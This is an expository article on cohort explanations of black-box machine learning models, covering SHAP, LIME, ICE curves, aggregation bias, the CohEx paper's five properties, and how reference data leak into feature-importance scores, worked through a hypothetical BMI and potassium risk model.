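# Cohort explanations of black-box models: what they should satisfy and how to produce them with supervised clustering

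## What a cohort explanation adds to global and local ones

A cohort explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves on a group of similar cases. Most methods in explainable artificial intelligence produce either global explanations, which cover the whole model, or local explanations, which cover a single prediction. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists the cohort as a third scale between these and describes it as a subgroup in a data set or a subspace in the model's decision space. A hospital that uses a model to predict a disease might want a local explanation for a patient who disputes a result, a global one for an audit, and a cohort one to find out whether the model works differently for, say, underweight patients.

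### Black boxes and feature importance

An instance is one row of data, such as a patient or a loan application, and its columns are the features. The target model is the model being explained, and it turns an instance into a prediction. An explanation method treats the target model as a black box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It feeds in rows, some of them artificial, and records the predictions. "Black box" describes the method's access to the model, which may itself be simple. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, explained a decision tree only two questions deep without using its structure. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, favoured treating models as black boxes because many of the best classifiers are hard to interpret and a method that needs only predictions will also work on future models.

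Feature importance is a common form of explanation that assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction, or to the model's behaviour in general. The vector of these numbers for one instance is its local explanation. Methods differ mainly in how they define "contributed".

A hypothetical disorder from Meng, Larke and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation*, makes the differences visible. (The same paper presents TagHort, a method that describes cohorts with short tags.) The disorder mostly affects people with a low body mass index (BMI) who consume too little potassium, and people with a high BMI who consume too much. Suppose that a model has learned this pattern and predicts a 50% risk for anyone who consumes 3 grams of potassium a day. For patients with a BMI of 25 or more, each extra gram raises the predicted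 risk by 20 percentage points. For patients below 25, each extra gram lowers it by 20 points. Eight patients then get these predictions:

| Patient | BMI | Potassium (g/day) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 4.0 | 70% |
| B | 19 | 2.0 | 70% |
| C | 21 | 4.5 | 20% |
| D | 37 | 2.0 | 30% |
| E | 33 | 4.5 | 80% |
| F | 18 | 4.0 | 30% |
| G | 22 | 1.5 | 80% |
| H | 36 | 1.5 | 20% |

### SHAP and its reference data

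SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, with the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. The rule requires the prediction that the model would make without some of the features, and most models cannot accept a row with blanks. The usual solution is to fill the blanks from a set of reference data *R*, often called background data. For an instance *x* and a subset *S* of its features, the explainer keeps the features in *S* at the values they have in *x*, takes all the others from a reference row *z*, and averages the model's predictions over the reference rows:

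$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{z\in R} f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})$$

The importance of feature *i* is then a weighted average of what *i* adds to each subset that lacks it, where *F* is the set of all features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights make this equal to the average contribution of *i* over all orders in which the features could join. The scores for one instance sum to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction on the reference data. Lundberg and Lee used a conditional expectation to handle missing features. Filling in those features from reference rows approximates that expectation by assuming the features are independent.

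Suppose we explain the prediction for patient E, using all eight patients as reference data. With no features known, the average prediction is 50%. With only potassium known (4.5 g), half the reference rows have a low BMI and give a prediction of 20%, and half have a high BMI and give 80%, so the average is still 50%. With only BMI known, it is also 50%, because the eight potassium values average 3 g. With both known, it is 80%. Potassium therefore adds 0 points when it is added first and 30 when it is added second, so its score is the average, 15. BMI also scores 15. The whole effect comes from the combination of the two features, and SHAP divides it equally between them. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, proved that this version of SHAP always divides joint effects equally, so each feature gets half of a two-feature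 effect, a third of a three-feature effect, and so on.

If the reference data contain only the four high-BMI patients, potassium alone moves the prediction from 50% to 80% and BMI alone does not change it, so potassium scores 30 and BMI scores 0. The model, the patient and the prediction have not changed. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives a similar medical example, in which the features that matter for an older man relative to the general population differ from those that matter relative to other older men. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the reference data as part of the definition of a SHAP score, so a different reference set defines a different quantity, even if the computation is exact.

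### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), replaces the model near one instance with a simpler one. LIME generates many perturbed copies of the instance, obtains the target model's prediction for each, weights the copies by closeness to the original and fits a linear model *g* to the results. In symbols, it chooses *g* to minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

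Here *D* is a distance, σ sets how far "near" extends, and Ω penalises a *g* with too many terms for a person to read. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. For the disorder, the potassium coefficient is the change in predicted risk for one more gram. It should be close to −20 or +20 if σ is small enough to keep most of the weight on the patient's own side of the BMI boundary. With a wide σ, the copies of patient G (BMI 22) would include many with a high BMI, and the coefficient would mix two opposite effects. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful local explanation need not hold elsewhere, since a feature that matters globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

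### Curves in place of numbers

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the shape of a feature's effect on one instance's prediction, which a single score cannot. It plots the prediction as that feature moves across its range while the instance's other features stay fixed. For patient E, the curve rises from 10% at 1 g of potassium to 90% at 5 g, and for patient B it falls from 90% to 10%. The partial dependence plot, an older tool from the statistician Jerome Friedman, is the average of the ICE curves. In this example, the eight curves lie along two lines that cross at 3 g, and their average is flat at 50%. A reader who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that potassium has no effect on the model's predictions.

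Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* to expose this kind of mistake. They simulated 1,000 observations in which an outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one variable if a second variable was positive, and fell by 5 if it was negative. They then trained a gradient boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) on the data. The model's partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful relationship, while the ICE curves sloped clearly up or down. A model of Boston house prices showed the same pattern less starkly. The average curve for home age was largely flat, but predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes had more rooms than the median and fell with age in the rest.

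### Aggregation bias

Suppose LIME returns the following potassium slopes for patients A to H: +22, −21, −18, +19, +23, −22, −19, +20. Their magnitudes differ slightly from 20 because LIME draws its copies at random and a few land across the BMI boundary. The average slope, +0.5, is badly wrong as a global explanation because no patient's slope is within 18 points of it. Averaging the absolute values gives 20.5, which shows that potassium matters but not in which direction.

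Signed SHAP scores would also hide the contrast, because they cancel when averaged. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, w(x − E[x]), which averages to zero over the reference data whatever the weight is. The eight patients' potassium scores average to zero over the whole table and within each BMI group. Global SHAP summaries therefore usually average absolute values. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proved in *$\phi$-Table* that such a summary can rank a feature first even when the feature has no overall direction. Their example was a model containing the square of a symmetric variable, which pushes the prediction up at both ends of its range.

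The error in the +0.5 is called aggregation bias, which occurs when an average of local effects fails to represent many of the instances behind it. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, traced it mainly to interactions that the model has learned. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as potassium's effect depends on BMI here. If a feature interacts with no others, the model is the sum of a part that uses only that feature and a part that uses only the rest. The feature's ICE curves all have the same shape, so the average curve shows its effect accurately for every instance. Their real-data example was a model of bicycle rentals, in which the hour of the day affects predicted demand differently on working days and days off. *REPID* (2022), an earlier paper on the same problem,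 makes the stronger claim that the affected global explanations are usually unrepresentative or invalid for many individuals.

Local explanations avoid the averaging, but the reader has to find the pattern. That takes a minute with eight slopes and a BMI column. The real model in the TagHort paper predicts inflammation from 37 features describing diet and personal characteristics. Meng and colleagues computed SHAP scores for 2,582 people, so the reader would have to search about 95,500 numbers.

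Single scores can also be unreliable. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration when the explanation was first run. A second run with the same model and input gave savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

Two cohorts are enough to explain the potassium example. Among low-BMI patients, an extra gram lowers the predicted risk by 20 points on average, and among high-BMI patients it raises the risk by 21. Each figure comes with the condition under which it holds. In the CohEx paper, Meng and colleagues also expect that averaging over similar instances should cancel some of the noise in single explanations, much as averaging many weak predictors does. That is plausible for random noise, but averaging does not remove a distortion that all members share, such as SHAP's equal division of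 credit between BMI and potassium.

### A range of scopes

Global, cohort and local explanations lie on a range set by the number of cohorts. One cohort containing every instance gives a global explanation, and one cohort per instance gives a set of local ones. In the example, the average squared difference between a patient's own slope and the slope reported for their cohort is 423 with one cohort, 2.5 with two and 0 with eight. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first split, and the six further cohorts mostly reflect LIME's sampling noise. If the model's slopes did not differ between groups of patients, the first split would also make little difference. *Effector* (2024), a software package for this kind of analysis, computes how much the effects for individual instances differ from each average curve and uses the result to determine whether a single global curve is enough.

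*Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that a cohort explanation can be treated as a global explanation of a sub-population or as a collection of local explanations. The two approaches can give different scores. Computing SHAP scores for the high-BMI patients against all eight patients, then averaging their absolute values, gives 12.5 for both potassium and BMI. Treating the high-BMI patients as their own population, with reference data taken only from them, gives 25 for potassium and 0 for BMI. BMI still matters to the model in the second case, but its role appears in the description of the group rather than in the scores.

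### Other names, and a neighbouring problem

Cohort explanations have no standard name. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) and many papers on effect curves use "regional", others use "subgroup", and *ReasonX* (2026) uses "group explanations" for sub-populations "sometimes called cohorts or profiles". The *ReasonX* term is narrower than most because it requires members to share a prediction as well as an explanation. It is also useful to distinguish a cohort, which is a set of instances, from the region of the input space that they occupy. For example, patients A, D, E and H are a cohort, while "BMI of 25 or more" is a region that also covers patients nobody has seen yet.

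Explaining clusters is a separate task from producing cohort explanations, although the two use confusingly similar vocabulary. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) starts with an analyst who has sorted census records into three clusters and wants to know what each contains. The system describes each cluster with rules, such as an age between 16 and 35 and a middling level of education. That rule fits 92% of the members of one cluster, while 4% of the records that satisfy it belong to other clusters. Cluster-Explorer explains the clusters rather than a predictive model, whereas a cohort explanation uses clusters to organise what is known about a model.

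Groups that look natural in the data may not correspond to differences in the model's behavior. The potassium values in the table fall into two clumps, 1.5 to 2 g and 4 to 4.5 g. Splitting the data between them gives average slopes of −0.25 and +1.25, but reduces the average squared difference only from 423 to 422.

### Two decisions

Every method for producing a cohort explanation has to decide how to form the groups and what to report about each. Here the patients should be divided by BMI. If they are divided by potassium instead, no choice of summary can correct the error. Even with the BMI groups, SHAP scores computed against all eight patients credit BMI with half of an effect that, within the group, is due to potassium.

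Amoukou and Brunel first group instances with similar feature importance and then report the average importance within each group. Meng and colleagues propose five properties that the result should have, and argue in the CohEx paper that the two steps cannot follow a fixed order. The best groups depend on the explanations, and if the explainer uses only a group's own members as reference data, the explanations change whenever the groups do. Patient E's potassium score of 15 suits one grouping and the score of 30 suits another, so a method that chooses the groups using the score of 15 may end up reporting 30.

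## Setting the requirements: five properties of a good cohort explanation

When a method forms groups with one set of scores and reports another, we need a standard for judging the result. In the CohEx paper, Meng and colleagues propose five properties: generalizability, conciseness, disjoint cohorts, cohort locality and stability. They list only properties that matter for cohorts in particular and refer readers to earlier surveys for those that any explanation should satisfy.

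In the formulas below, *X* is the data set, *X<sub>j</sub>* is one of its *k* cohorts, and ω(x | X<sub>j</sub>) is the local explanation of instance *x* when the explainer uses reference data only from that cohort. The cohort's explanation, *e<sub>j</sub>*, is the average of its members' local explanations. The double bars with a 2 stand for squared distance, the sum over features of the squared differences between two explanations.

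### Generalizability and conciseness

A cohort explanation generalizes well if it is close to the local explanation of every member. This property guards against aggregation bias, and its measure is a loss, so lower is better:

$$L_{\text{generalizability}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert \omega(x\mid X_j)-e_j\rVert^2$$

The single potassium slope of +0.5 for all eight patients fails, with a loss of 423. This loss uses only the instances that formed the cohorts, whereas "generalization" in machine learning usually means performance on new data.

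A concise explanation keeps the number of cohorts, *k*, low without sacrificing much generalizability, because people can compare a few explanations but not thousands. Giving each of the eight patients a separate cohort fails this requirement, even though the loss is 0.

### Disjoint cohorts

Cohorts should divide the feature space into disjoint regions, since otherwise it would be hard to describe what each cohort represents. Placing each known instance in exactly one cohort does not guarantee this. For example, if two cohorts are described as "BMI of 25 or more" and "more than 3 g of potassium", a new patient with a BMI of 30 who consumes 4 g of potassium belongs to both. This property has no formula, so a method is judged only on whether it guarantees disjoint regions.

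Meng and colleagues apply the disjointness property more strictly than its name suggests. They fault VINE, an earlier method that clusters instances by their explanations alone, because it can put distant instances in the same cohort when their explanations match. For example, a cohort of the lightest and heaviest patients would not overlap with a cohort of everyone in between, but it would still violate the property because its region is in two pieces. The other methods in their comparison satisfy the property because they separate cohorts with flat boundaries.

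### Cohort locality

A cohort's explanation should describe the model only where the cohort's condition holds. If two models behave identically inside the cohort, they should therefore have the same explanation for it, even if they behave differently outside it.

SHAP scores computed against the whole data set fail this test. Suppose a second model makes the same predictions as the first for high-BMI patients but predicts a 50% risk for everyone with a BMI below 25. With all eight patients as reference data, patient E's scores change from 15 points each for potassium and BMI to 22.5 for potassium and 7.5 for BMI, although the predictions for patients like E are the same. With only high-BMI patients as reference data, E's scores are 30 for potassium and 0 for BMI under both models.

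To measure locality, Meng and colleagues build an altered model for each cohort. It copies the target model *f* inside the cohort and gives random answers outside it with probability *p*:

$$\tilde f_j(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x\in X_j\\ f(x) & \text{if } x\notin X_j,\ \text{with probability } 1-p\\ \text{a random answer} & \text{if } x\notin X_j,\ \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

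The random answer is a random class for a classifier, or a value drawn from the distribution of the labels for a model that predicts a quantity. The loss is the expected squared distance between each cohort's explanation for the real model and its explanation for the altered one, *ẽ<sub>j</sub>*:

$$L_{\text{locality}}(p)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert e_j-\tilde e_j\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

"Inside the cohort" could mean only the member rows or the whole region around them. SHAP feeds the model mixed rows that match no patient in the table, such as one with patient E's potassium and patient D's BMI. If only member rows count as inside, the altered model's outputs for mixed rows may be random, so the scores would change even with reference data from the cohort alone. If the whole region counts, the BMI cohorts avoid this problem because any mixture of two high-BMI patients still has a high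 BMI. If a cohort has a slanted boundary, though, a mixture of two members can fall outside it.

### Stability

A cohort explanation should not depend on accidents of the computation or on small changes to the cohorts. Meng and colleagues measure this in two ways. For cohort stability they run the method *t* times on the same data and compare the cohort assignments of each later run, *a<sup>i</sup>*, with those of the first:

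$$S_{\text{cohort stability}}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=2}^{t}\text{ARI}(a^1,a^i)$$

A method that splits the patients by BMI in one run and by potassium in the next fails.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is a standard score for the similarity of two groupings. The unadjusted Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs of instances on which the groupings agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two instances together or both keep them apart, so the numbering of the groups does not matter. Eight patients make 28 pairs. The split by BMI and the split by potassium agree on 12 of them, which gives an RI of 0.43.

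That looks like partial agreement, but random groupings also agree on many pairs. The adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result so that identical groupings score 1:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{RI}-\mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1-\mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

The usual model of chance keeps the group sizes and shuffles the instances among the groups. If there are *N* pairs in all, and the two groupings put *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> of them together, the expected value, as Gates and Ahn (2017) give it in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, is

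$$\mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]=\frac{2P_1P_2-N(P_1+P_2)+N^2}{N^2}$$

Both splits put 12 pairs together, so the expected value is 0.51 and the adjusted index is −0.17, slightly worse than chance. If the second run instead repeats the BMI split but puts patient G in the high-BMI group, the runs agree on 21 pairs and the adjusted index is 0.49, so misplacing one patient in eight roughly halves the score. The correction can matter as much in larger comparisons. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) includes a case with a Rand index of 0.677 and an adjusted index of −0.014. The lowest possible adjusted index is −0.5, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's widely used *adjusted_rand_score*.

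*Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that large groups largely determine the index because they contain most of the pairs. A high score can therefore hide an unstable small cohort. The printed formula for cohort stability also divides *t* − 1 comparisons by *t*, so ten identical runs would score 0.9 instead of 1. Meng and colleagues report scores of 100% for some methods, so they presumably divided by *t* − 1.

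Importance stability takes the cohorts as given and measures how far each explanation moves when one more instance *x* joins:

$$L_{\text{importance stability}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert e_j-e_{X_j\cup\{x\}}\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The average LIME slope of the four high-BMI patients is 21, and adding patient C, whose slope is −18, lowers the average to 13.2. Meng and colleagues also want explanations to be robust to changes in the target model, but neither stability measure involves changing the model.

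### Which properties are peculiar to cohorts

Meng and colleagues compare the three scopes as follows:

| Property | Global explanation | Cohort explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Over the whole model | Within each cohort | Does not apply |
| Conciseness | Highest | Adjustable | Lowest |
| Disjoint cohorts | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Cohort locality | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
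| Stability | To changes in the model | To changes in the model and in the cohorts | To changes in the model |

Disjointness and locality are specific to cohort explanations because they concern cohort boundaries. A global explanation covers every instance, so no information can leak in from outside. Local explanations have a similar problem, although locality as defined does not cover them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026; a Rashomon set is a collection of different models that predict about equally well) includes the principle that explanations of realistic instances should not depend on the model's behavior on unrealistic ones.

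### Conflicts between the properties

If the local explanations stay fixed, splitting a cohort never raises the generalizability loss, because the two new averages fit their members at least as well as the old one did. Judging by this loss alone would therefore always favour more cohorts, so the conciseness requirement is needed to limit their number. The user decides how much improvement justifies another cohort.

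Recomputing the scores removes that guarantee, and locality and generalizability can then conflict. With all eight patients in one cohort, the SHAP scores give a loss of 325. After a split by BMI with recomputed scores, potassium receives all the credit it had shared with BMI, and the loss rises to 650, even though the split is correct. SHAP scores depend on how much potassium a patient consumes, so they vary within a cohort even where the model follows a single rule. Meng and colleagues found a milder case in a simulated medical example with SHAP, where CohEx had a slightly higher loss than two methods that kept the original scores. They considered this a trade-off for more informative explanations.

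Disjointness can also make an explanation longer. Suppose there are four more patients with a BMI above 40, and the model treats them like the low-BMI group, so each extra gram of potassium lowers their risk by 20 points. Ignoring LIME's noise, two cohorts could explain all twelve patients perfectly if one contained both the low-BMI group and the four new patients. If every region must be in one piece, the user has to accept either a third cohort or a loss of about 267. A third cohort with a repeated explanation adds little length here, but repetition would add more for a model with many separate regions of similar behaviour.

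Importance stability can favour the wrong groups, depending on where the added instance comes from, which the formula doesn't specify. If the LIME slopes stay fixed and the new patient is equally likely to resemble any of the eight, the loss is 67 for the split by BMI and 34 for the useless split by potassium. The BMI cohorts have very different averages, so adding a patient from the wrong side of the split changes them a lot, whereas both potassium cohorts already average close to zero. If new patients come only from a cohort's own region, the loss is 0.2 for BMI and 34 for potassium, so the BMI split is clearly better.

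A method can easily achieve cohort stability by sacrificing the other properties. For example, a method that always splits the data at the median of the first column will score 1 without using any information about the model.

CohEx resolves most of these conflicts by design. It minimises the generalizability loss plus a penalty for exceeding an expected number of cohorts, defines cohorts so that they are always disjoint, and recomputes explanations to improve locality. Its objective does not include stability.

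### What other authors require

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, begin with the fact that explanation methods often contradict each other about the same model. Their main requirement is that different methods should agree within a region. For two methods with scores φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub>, the disagreement in a region Ω is

$$R(\Omega)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\Omega}\Bigl[\sum_{i}\ell\bigl(\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

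where *i* runs over the features and ℓ can be the absolute value or the square. The three scores for patient E's potassium (0 alone, 30 when added last and 15 from SHAP) all become 30 with reference data from the high-BMI patients only.

Herbinger and colleagues also want few, disjoint regions, and they restrict the reference data to each region, so their requirements overlap with conciseness, disjointness and locality. They do not require the members of a region to have similar scores. Their requirements therefore favor the BMI split, which doubles the generalizability loss for SHAP but reduces the squared disagreement between the "alone" and "added last" scores from 1,300 to 0. For this model, agreement is the better criterion. However, full agreement may need many splits, especially where effects change smoothly, which would make the explanation less concise.

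Amoukou and Brunel put relevance first. They require, locally, that a feature get no importance if it neither affects the model's output nor depends statistically on features that do. One of their test models adds features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or negative, and adds features 3 and 4 otherwise. For an instance with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 should therefore get zero importance, but SHAP generally gives them some. Like cohort locality, this requirement is meant to exclude influence from elsewhere in the input space, but it compares the scores with the model's behavior, whereas the locality loss compares one explanation with another. Amoukou and Brunel also want each feature's importance to vary little within a region, which is close to generalizability.

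In the TagHort paper, Meng and colleagues add the requirement of a short, readable description. Disjoint cohorts can still be unreadable. A cohort might consist of everyone who is closer to one representative patient than to any other, and with dozens of features few readers could work out who that includes. TagHort's tags, such as "female" and "never smoked", avoid this problem, and every member must have all of the cohort's tags. The measure is the number of tags on the cohort that has the fewest:

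$$\text{descriptiveness}=\min_{j}|S_j|$$

Here *S<sub>j</sub>* is the set of tags for cohort *j*. TagHort maximises this number, because each shared tag adds information about the members, and the lists stay short compared with the full set of available tags.

Tags do not guarantee disjoint cohorts, because two cohorts can share tags and a new patient may match several. All members of one cohort in the inflammation study were women who had never smoked, but not every such woman necessarily belonged to it. Meng and colleagues describe the tags as necessary conditions for having a certain explanation, whereas a disjoint region gives a sufficient condition. A doctor with a new patient needs a sufficient condition, but necessary conditions may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what the members have in common.

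Similar requirements predate CohEx. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) explains a classifier with separate rules for different subspaces and measures fidelity, unambiguity and interpretability. Fidelity depends on how many instances the rules label differently from the black box. Unambiguity means that the rules overlap little and cover much of the data, and interpretability depends partly on the number and length of the rules. *Incremental XAI* (2024) adds consistency between subspaces, criticising earlier methods whose explanations could use different attributes in each one. CohEx's five properties include neither this consistency nor a direct comparison with the model's predictions.

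### Whether the five properties are sufficient

An explanation can be wrong for every instance and still satisfy all five properties. For example, an explainer could return zero for every feature of every patient, with cohorts defined by a fixed split at a BMI of 25. Each member's explanation equals the cohort's, so the generalizability loss is 0. There are only two cohorts, and they are disjoint. Changing the model outside a cohort does not change the zeros, repeated runs give the same split, and new members leave the averages unchanged. *ExSum* (2022) describes the same all-zero explanation as "trivially understandable but completely wrong".

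The 2026 paper on Rashomon sets would exclude this case with its principle that explanations should depend on the model being explained. But that principle would not catch a less obvious error, such as a bug that reverses the sign of every LIME slope. The explanations would still depend on the model, but they would now show potassium raising the risk of low-BMI patients. The generalizability loss would still be 2.5, and the other four properties would also be unaffected, because reversing all the signs does not change the distance between any two explanations. Swapping the scores for BMI and potassium throughout would not change those distances either. All the formulas compare explanations with other explanations, or cohort assignments with other assignments, and none compares an explanation with the model's predictions.

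Accurate scores can also satisfy the properties but leave out what the reader most needs to know. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns feature 2 when feature 1 is positive and minus feature 2 when it is negative. Their basic importance measure squares the effects, so it gives the same scores on both sides even though the model behaves in opposite ways. The same problem would arise in the potassium example if LIME reported only the sizes of the slopes. A single cohort of all eight patients would then have a loss of 2.75, almost as good as the 2.5 for two cohorts with signed slopes, so one cohort would look sufficient.

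The five properties apply to the step from local explanations to cohorts, and they assume that the local explainer is sound. A fidelity test can catch some of the local explainer's errors. For example, Patient A consumes 4 g of potassium and has a predicted risk of 70%, which the model raises to 90% with one more gram. The correct LIME slope of +22 percentage points per gram gives 92%, while the reversed slope gives 48%.

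Even high fidelity does not guarantee a correct explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites experiments by Guidotti that compared explanations with known correct answers. As the number of features grew, rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rules. Feature-importance explainers missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weight.

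## Choosing the explainer and its reference data

Explanations computed against the whole data set lack cohort locality. Averaging them over a cohort's members does not fix this, because each explanation is influenced by data outside the cohort.

### Leakage from outside the cohort

The switching model from Amoukou and Brunel's paper makes this influence easy to calculate:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

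The six features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the model never uses *x*<sub>5</sub>. For an instance with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0.8, *x*<sub>4</sub> = −0.6 and a negative *x*<sub>6</sub>, the model predicts 0.6, and features 3 and 4 do not affect this prediction.

The SHAP scores depend on *v*(*S*), the average prediction when only the features in *S* keep the instance's values. Any unknown feature among the first four contributes zero on average. If feature 6 is known, *v*(*S*) is the sum of the known values among *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. If feature 6 is unknown, *v*(*S*) is half the sum of the known values among *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, because feature 6 is negative in half the reference rows and positive in the other half.

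Adding feature 3 therefore raises the average by 0.4 if feature 6 is unknown and leaves it unchanged if feature 6 is known. Feature 6 comes before feature 3 in half of all orders, so feature 3 scores 0.20. Similarly, feature 4 scores −0.15. Feature 1 adds 0.4 if feature 6 is known and 0.2 if it is not, so it scores 0.30, and feature 2 scores 0.15. Adding feature 6 changes the average by half the difference between the sum of the known values on the active side and the sum of those on the inactive side. Each value is already known in half of the orders, so feature 6 scores (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.10. The scores sum to 0.6, as they should, but feature 3 scores higher than feature 2 even though the model uses only feature 2 of the two for this instance.

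If all the reference rows have a negative *x*<sub>6</sub>, the model equals *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> on every row that SHAP constructs. Features 1 and 2 then score 0.4 and 0.2, and the others score zero.

Suppose we average the absolute scores over the cohort with negative *x*<sub>6</sub>. With global reference data, features 1 and 2 get 0.375 each, features 3 and 4 get 0.125 each, and feature 6 gets 0.233. A larger cohort would make the 0.125 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to zero. With the cohort's own reference data, features 1 and 2 get 0.5 each and the rest get 0.

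The size of the leak depends on how much of the data lies on the other side of the switch and what the model does there. Feature 3's score is half the probability that *x*<sub>6</sub> is positive, multiplied by the coefficient of *x*<sub>3</sub> and by the distance of *x*<sub>3</sub> from its mean. If only 10% of rows had a positive *x*<sub>6</sub>, the score would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. If the coefficient of *x*<sub>3</sub> were 10 instead of 1, the score would be 2.0, more than three times the prediction it is meant to explain.

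Theorem 2.1 of Amoukou and Brunel generalises the example to models that follow a different linear formula in each of several disjoint boxes, when the features are independent. A feature's SHAP score is then a sum with one term for every box, including those that do not contain the instance. A feature can therefore receive importance even if its coefficient is zero in the instance's own box and no box boundary depends on it. The terms for other boxes come from subsets that leave out the features separating the instance from those boxes. Values from the reference rows replace the omitted features and can move the instance into another box.

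The theorem matters beyond toy models because many neural networks are also piecewise linear, and Amoukou and Brunel apply its conclusion to them. The proof does not quite cover these networks because their linear regions usually have slanted boundaries, but substituting values from the reference rows can move an instance across those boundaries too.

LIME has a similar problem if its perturbed copies cross the switch. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, the best linear fit to this model has a slope of 0.5 for each of features 1 to 4, whichever instance we explain. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that LIME for tabular data also samples from a global distribution. They tested a model that returns 2*x*<sub>2</sub>² when *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and −*x*<sub>2</sub>² otherwise. With *x*<sub>2</sub>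 held at 2, both SHAP and LIME gave feature 1 a constant importance on each side of the switch, however far the instance was from it.

Averaging helps with noise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose "Smoothed SHAP", which averages the scores of nearby instances and is useful if a feature such as body weight varies during the day or comes from unreliable scales. Averaging does not help in the CohEx paper's simulated medical example, where a model predicts a disease from age and family history. LIME, run on the whole data set, gave age the higher importance for almost every patient, so the average over almost any group of patients would rank age first. When Meng and colleagues recomputed the explanations inside each cohort, they found one where family history mattered more. This matched the model, whose main decision boundary in that region depends on family history.

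### Recomputing explanations inside the cohort

Recomputation means recalculating a cohort's local explanations with only its members as reference data. CohEx does this each time it changes the cohorts. Herbinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods that divide the input space step by step should also recalculate Shapley values after every split, because the old values do not represent the effects within the new regions.

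*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) independently supports restricting the reference data. Its example model returns *x*<sub>0</sub> if *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero or more and *x*<sub>2</sub> otherwise. With the whole data set as reference, three global importance measures disagreed strongly about *x*<sub>1</sub>. The three measures agreed closely when Laberge and colleagues split the data at a value of *x*<sub>1</sub> near zero and used each part as its own reference.

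However, recomputed scores measure something different, because they compare the prediction with a different average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with "Neighbourhood SHAP", which gives more weight to reference rows close to the instance. In their example, the instance is at the bottom of a local dip in the model's predictions, but its prediction is still above the overall average. Ordinary SHAP correctly gives it a positive score relative to the overall average, and Neighbourhood SHAP correctly gives it a negative score relative to the nearby average.

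Scores also shrink as the reference data become more alike. Neighbourhood SHAP scores approach zero as the neighbourhood narrows, and a cohort with one member has scores of exactly zero because the only reference row is the instance itself. In the switching model, feature 1 has a mean absolute score of 0.5 in the cohort with negative *x*<sub>6</sub>. If the cohort also required *x*<sub>1</sub> to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the score would be 0.05, although the model's coefficient would still be 1. Raw scores from narrow and wide cohorts are therefore not comparable. To compare Neighbourhood SHAP with ordinary SHAP, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing each set of scores by the sum of its absolute values or by its standard deviation. The same adjustment works between cohorts.

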